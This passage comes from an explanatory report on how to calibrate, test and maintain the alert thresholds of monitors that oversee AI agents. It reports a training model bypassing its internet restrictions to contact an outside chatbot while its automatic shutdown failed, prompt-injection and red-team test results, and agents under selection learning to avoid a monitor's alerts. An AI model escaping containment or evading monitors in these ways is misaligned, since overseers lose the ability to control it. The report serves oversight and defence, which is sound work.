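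The larger doubt is whether people would have acted on the page. They had warnings in May and June and did not stop the agents. A day's notice would have given responders enough time if they had followed the new 30-minute rule, but it would not have helped if they had repeated the decision of 27 June.

### The first public test of the rules

On 20 September, a model in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's report, the model received its first outside reply at 09:50, the monitor raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run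 sooner but failed, and that someone eventually stopped it by hand.

Detection and notification worked well, taking 12 and 3 minutes respectively. The stop came two hours and 32 minutes after the alert, although the rule allowed 30 minutes. The harm seems to have been slight, because the model sent the chatbot 18 more questions and still failed its task. But a company that measured only how quickly people acknowledge alerts would have recorded this response as a success.

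OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot reports that work would resume only after OpenAI had validated its fixes and completed more adversarial testing. OpenAI would not resume the model involved, and planned instead to start a fresh run with better alignment training. These conditions are much stricter than the one it applied on 7 July, because they address the model's behaviour as well as the route it found.

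On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on such models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

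卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a second team member has to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and each can veto the training run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause all affected training immediately if a new problem undermines the case. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

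The guidelines also require training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This addresses the gap in the August rules, but it would not have ended the run of 20 September, because someone acknowledged that alert within three minutes. The invented company should therefore keep its timer running after an acknowledgement, and cancel the automatic stop only when it has confirmed that the agents have stopped or a named engineer has recorded a reason for letting them continue. The program that carries out the stop should run separately from whatever it has to shut down, and check afterwards that no agent is still working.

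By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which its models use tools and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits the company to training its frontier models without live internet access. Good containment gives responders more time, since an agent with no way out can do less damage in two and a half hours. But OpenAI had also intended its July sandboxes to have no way out, so extending the response deadline because of containment alone would be unwise.

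## How are thresholds calibrated and tested?

OpenAI found out during a real incident that its automatic shutdown didn't work. Tests can reveal such faults earlier, and they can also show whether a threshold catches what it should. The thresholds derived so far rest on estimates of how common danger is and how well the monitor detects it. Calibration replaces those estimates with measurements, in seven steps:

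1. Define the events that need intervention.
2. Collect past and staged cases, and have people label which ones needed it.
3. At each candidate threshold, measure the share of dangerous cases caught and the share of harmless cases flagged.
4. Choose a threshold by its cost and by how many alerts the staff can answer.
5. Confirm the result on cases that played no part in the choice.
6. Run the monitor on live work without letting it alert or stop anyone.
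7. Give it authority, starting with a few agents.

### Choosing among three thresholds

The definition has to be clear enough that two people label a case the same way. The invented company can have both engineers label the same 100 cases without seeing the monitor's scores. If they disagree about 20 of them, they should rewrite the definition before labelling any more.

Dangerous cases are scarce, and even Anthropic had only 52 real ones for testing its classifier. Suppose the company collects 200 from incident reports, actions that engineers refused, and staged attempts. (The company's figures are invented throughout this section.) To measure false alarms, it uses the roughly 20,000 actions from two ordinary days. The engineers need to read only those that scored at least 40, the lowest of the three candidate thresholds, because the rest would never raise an alert.

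The table applies the measured rates to a day with 10 dangerous actions among 10,000. As before, each miss takes up 100 minutes and each alert takes up six.

| Threshold | Dangerous caught | Harmless flagged | Alerts a day | Minutes on alerts | Minutes lost to misses | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65% | 0.1% | 16 | 99 | 350 | 449 |
| 60 | 80% | 0.2% | 28 | 168 | 200 | 368 |
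| 40 | 92% | 1.5% | 159 | 954 | 80 | 1,034 |

Of the three thresholds, 60 results in the least lost time, and it would still do so if each miss lost anywhere from about 46 to 655 minutes. If a miss lost more than that, a threshold of 40 would be better by this calculation, but its alerts would fill over 99% of the engineers' 960 working minutes and the queue would become very long, so the company would need more staff before using it.

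The company then tests the threshold of 60 on 200 other dangerous cases and catches 150 of them, or 75%. Some drop is normal, because the company chose the threshold that looked best on the first set, and part of that advantage may have been luck. With 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 81%. If the company now tries 55 and 65 on the second set and keeps whichever does better, it will need a third set to confirm the result.

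An outside tester can prevent this by keeping its cases secret. Apollo Research tested Claude Code's strengthened classifier partly on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure combines the secret attacks with ones Anthropic had studied, so the rate on new attacks alone may be higher.

### Why a good overall score can mislead

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, with one point for each threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

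Joining the company's three points with straight lines gives a high area under the curve, about 0.96, but about 99% of that area lies where the monitor flags more than 1.5% of harmless actions, which is more alerts than the engineers could answer. A monitor that caught nothing while flagging less than 1.5% of harmless actions, and matched this one from there on, would still have an area of about 0.95.

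Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found this gap in monitors that read a language model's internal activity. Gao set each threshold so that no more than 5% of harmless cases should raise an alarm. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an area of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them. A monitor that predicted refusals had an area of 0.935 and caught 72% of them.

The gap was widest on AgentDojo, a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. One monitor had an area of 0.92 on single attempts but caught none of 38 dangerous cases. It also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was too high for the new cases. Other monitors' thresholds were too low, producing false alarm rates of 19% to 20% instead of the intended 10%. Gao used one small model for this test and treated ten attempts at a task as a single case, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. They do show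 that a threshold can be too high or too low for new cases even when the area looks good.

Some methods choose the threshold from the ROC curve without considering costs. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which detects malicious agents in a group, describes its method as equivalent to maximising the share of dangerous cases caught minus the share of harmless cases flagged. At the company, that rule would choose a threshold of 40, the most expensive of the three. The rule gives a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate the same weight as a one-percentage-point rise in the miss rate, although harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

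Precision measured on test data can mislead too, because failures are usually rarer in real use. In a test where 87% of runs failed, 98% of the flags from Naagarajan and Streif's detector were correct. They calculate that precision would drop to 6% if only 1% of runs failed, and they recommend setting the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle.

### How many cases are enough?

Before counting cases, the company has to decide whether a case is one action or a whole job, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of actions in a job, as it does with the number of agents. Gao calculates that if each action has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a job with ten independent actions has a 40% chance of raising at least one. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports this problem in a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor raised more false alarms than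 its target allowed when it was calibrated on separate stretches of time, but it met the target when it was calibrated on the machines' whole histories.

The company also needs enough harmless cases. Suppose it sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 independent harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases score above that threshold, the chance that none of the 59 did is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. The company therefore needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, and about 1,500 for a limit of 0.2%. One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms at all. Gao rightly does not count this as a perfect record on false alarms.

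The same arithmetic applies to misses. Suppose the monitor catches all 300 staged dangerous actions in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests approximates this limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. A single miss in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

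Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. After 520 clean tests, the odds that a model misbehaves 0.5% of the time rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it misbehaves 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Making tests more rigorous helps much more than adding tests. If a skilled attacker would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack raises the odds of safety by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that matching this increase with ordinary tests would take about 4,400 clean results for the 0.05% and 0.1% rates. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, though, and would have to be measured for a real attacker.

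All these figures assume independent tests. Suppose the company's 300 staged actions are really 30 commands in ten wordings each. If the monitor always treats the ten wordings alike, it has passed only 30 independent tests, and the limit is 10% instead of 1%. For anything in between, survey statisticians use

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of tests, m the size of each group and ρ the correlation within a group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55, which supports a limit of 5.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar adjustment to the error bars on language-model tests. For small test sets even that may fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

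In a published test of Claude Code, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 attacks ten times each against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, that would support a success rate below about 0.4% for attacks of this kind. If the ten repeats of each attack always gave the same result, it would support only a rate below about 4%. The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode adds, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with permission checks switched off, which is fewer than one in 720.

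### Causing failures on purpose

Waiting for real failures could take years, so engineers also cause them deliberately, a practice called fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the use of fault injection on live software to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that broke parts of the company's own systems to check that the rest kept working.

Each type of trigger needs its own injected fault to test it, and a similar but harmless event that should not set it off. The table uses thresholds from earlier examples.

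| Family | Should fire | Should stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure signal | Kill 12 of the 100 agents | Kill 5 |
| Missed deadline | Hold back an agent's heartbeats for a minute | Delay one heartbeat by 15 seconds |
| Deadlock | Make three agents each lock what the next one needs | Do the same, but give one of them a free alternative |
| Conflicting signals | Report the same disk as 70% and 80% full | Report it as 70% and 72% full |
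| Attempted violation | Send a command to delete a decoy backup | Send a command to delete a temporary file |

The tester should send the forbidden command directly through an agent's account, because an agent asked to send it may refuse, and the trigger would then have nothing to detect. More generally, the tester has to check that each fault took effect. If 30 of 100 planned faults never occur and the monitor misses five of the other 70, the miss rate is 7%. Counting the 30 as misses would give 35%, and counting them as detections would give 5%.

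In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 29,000 runs by groups of language-model agents. They dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered messages between the agents, and excluded any fault that never reached its target. Of the 15,882 faults that did, 80% ended in a failed task. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, that share was 76%, because the receiving agent could still read the message and carried on. A company that tests its triggers only with late or lost messages would therefore miss the faults that are hardest to detect, so it should also test with messages that arrive on time but have a line removed.

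*SSCBench* (2026), which covers 1,191 runs with injected faults, argues that a test shows an agent ignoring contrary evidence only if that evidence was visible before the agent first used a false report. If the company's second disk reading arrives after an agent has deleted files to free space, the test shows only that the agent acted on the first reading.

Two studies of robot swarms show why the company should test runs without faults and bursts of faults, as well as single faults. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), each robot in a fault-free swarm of 40 wrongly classed about one or two neighbours as faulty, on average across 144 combinations of timing settings. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) simulated 200 robots whose chance of a fault rose from 10% to 35% for 20 seconds. The detector caught a larger share of faults during the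 burst, but there were so many more faults that a substantial number still went undetected, and the swarm lost around half its robots. A detector that catches 80% of faults at the lower rate must catch 94% at the higher rate to keep the number of undetected faults the same.

Simulation can repeat a rare combination of faults thousands of times, without harming anyone, to find which faults a trigger misses. But it can't measure how often those faults occur in real work, or include a fault that nobody thought of. Staged cases may also be easier to detect than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed a smaller share of synthetic examples of data leaks than of real dangerous actions, although the two sets contained different kinds of action.

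### Running without authority

In a shadow run, the monitor scores live work, but nobody sees its alerts and it can't stop anything. The company then compares what the monitor would have done with what happened.

The strongest evidence for this step comes from medicine. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. The area under its ROC curve was 0.90 during development but 0.50 on new patients, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the area was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two more sets of patients. Because doctors had not seen the predictions, the failure affected nobody's treatment.

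A shadow run can also catch problems that no test set contained. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a live agent system's output for invented content. On its first day, the monitor wrongly flagged a star rating that appeared in about ten sources as suspicious repetition. If it had been given authority to intervene, it would have raised the same false alarm every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms for the next 26 days. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because false alarms could still occur on up to about 11% of days, and the lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor would have caught a real problem.

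*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which a new usage limit counts what people have already used in the current period, so it can block them as soon as it takes effect. A shadow run lets administrators anticipate these blocks.

A shadow run can't show how people or agents respond to alerts. An agent that the live monitor would have paused keeps working and may trigger ten more alerts, so the alert count could be too high. Engineers also don't receive the false alarms, so the run can't show whether they would tire of them. The monitor should therefore be given authority to intervene in stages. *SECUREVENT* (2026), on security monitoring, suggests that weak evidence should only produce a more detailed alert, moderate evidence should increase logging, and strong evidence should trigger throttling or quarantine. At the company, the monitor might spend two weeks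 alerting engineers about ten agents before it can pause any of them.

### Timing the whole response

A response can fail often even when each of its parts usually works. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of faults, 95% of its pages arrive, and the engineer answers 90% of those in time and decides correctly in 85% of the cases she answers. The whole chain then works for about 65% of faults, but a test of the monitor alone would measure only the 90% detection rate.

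The company can measure the chain by injecting a harmless fault without warning the engineers. The table shows one such drill at 3 a.m.

| Event | Minutes after the fault |
|---|---|
| Monitor detects it | 4 |
| Engineer's phone rings | 5 |
| She acknowledges the alert | 12 |
| She orders the agents to stop | 27 |
| The last agent stops | 41 |

As in OpenAI's September incident, the stop came long after the acknowledgement. Fourteen of the 41 minutes passed after the engineer had made the right decision, so a faster stop command would help more here than any change to the threshold. The company can also use the slower drills to set the human response time in its deadline calculations. Even 20 successful drills in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

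Surprise matters because people behave differently when they know what a test measures. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and the planted command did not run when they approved it. The company can copy both features by using decoy servers and telling only one manager when a drill is due. The engineers should know that drills happen, and the manager should cancel a drill if a real incident begins. Some drills should use an alarming but harmless event, because otherwise an engineer who stops everything would get a perfect score.

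### After deployment

A threshold that works well now may be wrong within months. A new model may produce different scores for the same risk, and new tasks may be dangerous more often. Increasing the group from 100 agents to 150 would raise the company's alerts from 28 a day to 42, if each agent did as much as before. Replacing one of the two engineers with someone who needs 12 minutes per alert instead of six would reduce the number of alerts the pair can answer from 160 a day to 120.

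The damage such changes do varies across published tests. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choices more random, the area under their detector's ROC curve fell only from 0.818 to 0.793, and recalibrating on new successful runs restored it to 0.814. The kidney model, however, lost all its ability to predict. Zhou and colleagues found that how agents pass work to one another can matter more than the model. Under communication faults, groups with a flat structure completed 53% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. Flat groups did better mainly when they had a second route to the missing information. The company should therefore recalibrate after reorganising its agents as well as after replacing their model.

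*ConfGuard* concludes that calibration data must come from the conditions the monitor will face. Three regular checks can show when those conditions have changed:

- Compare the number of alerts with the usual number. If alerts are independent and average 28 a day, fewer than 12 or more than 44 would be surprising. A sudden quiet spell deserves as much attention as a busy one, because a broken monitor is also quiet.
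- Send the monitor a few known dangerous commands every day, with no way for them to run, and check that it still flags them.
- Have an engineer read some of the actions that raised no alert.

The last check needs careful sampling. At a threshold of 60, the monitor misses about two dangerous actions a day among nearly 10,000 that it doesn't flag. An engineer who reads 20 of these at random each day will find a missed one about every 250 days. In the earlier table, about 131 actions a day score between 40 and 60, including 1.2 of the two misses. If she takes her 20 from that group, she will find a miss every five or six days, but she will never see one that scored below 40. The company has to find those through their effects, such as missing files or customers' complaints.

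Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the figures leave out any harm that those systems missed.

Healthcare has faced these questions for longer, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of published studies, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

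### Who may loosen a threshold

Engineers who receive 20 false alarms a day have a good reason to raise the threshold, and they may not discover a miss for months, so there is little pressure to lower it. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command, though each user was probably just trying to remove an annoying prompt.

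The company can make thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten. Either engineer may lower a threshold immediately during an incident, but she should check the effect on the queue the next day. Raising one should require a second person, a fresh run of the labelled cases, and a date on which the old value returns unless someone renews the change. Nobody should raise a threshold during an incident just to stop it from triggering.

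Agents should have no access to the threshold settings. A company whose agents reconfigure servers needs to state this rule explicitly, because the monitor's threshold is also a configuration value. Claude Code's default rules block an agent from changing its own permissions.

Threshold changes should also go into a log that nobody can rewrite. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, the system saves each policy change and its log entry together, so neither can exist without the other. It also shows administrators which version of a policy they have saved and which is in force. Without that distinction, an engineer might tighten a threshold and not realise that the monitor is still using the old one.

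### When agents adapt to the monitor

A monitor's score becomes less informative once the company uses it to choose or train its agents. Suppose the company tries 100 versions of its agents' instructions, 20 of which lead to dangerous actions. The monitor flags 16 of those 20 and, by mistake, eight of the 80 safe ones. The company keeps the 76 versions that weren't flagged, which reduces the dangerous share from 20% to about 5%. But if the company repeats the test with the same monitor, it will probably see no alerts, because the monitor can't detect the four dangerous versions that remain.

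This can happen without any agent intending to deceive anyone. The same selection happens if the company switches to the supplier whose agents raise the fewest alerts. Training against the score repeats the selection many times, so it can favour behaviour that avoids alerts as well as behaviour that is safe, and the company can't tell the two apart by counting alerts.

One remedy is a held-out monitor, which plays no part in training or selection. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's and it also caught 80% of dangerous versions, it would catch about three of the remaining four. If it used the same model and similar instructions, it would probably make some of the same errors and catch fewer. The company should compare the two monitors' alerts over time. If alerts from the first keep falling while those from the second don't, the agents are probably learning to avoid the first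 monitor's alerts without becoming safer.

The other remedy is to use different kinds of signals. Anthropic says its classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, complements monitors that read a model's reasoning. The classifier may catch a forbidden action even when the agent hides its reasons, while the monitors may detect the purpose behind actions that look harmless. Results are even harder to fake. For example, operators can test whether yesterday's backup can be restored without judging how suspicious any command looked.

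When a held-out monitor flags a dangerous version, the company has to remove that version, and the monitor is then no longer held out because its result has influenced the selection. After enough removals, the surviving agents will be those that neither monitor can detect. The company therefore needs to keep building new monitors and test cases, and to record which ones have already influenced its choice of agents.
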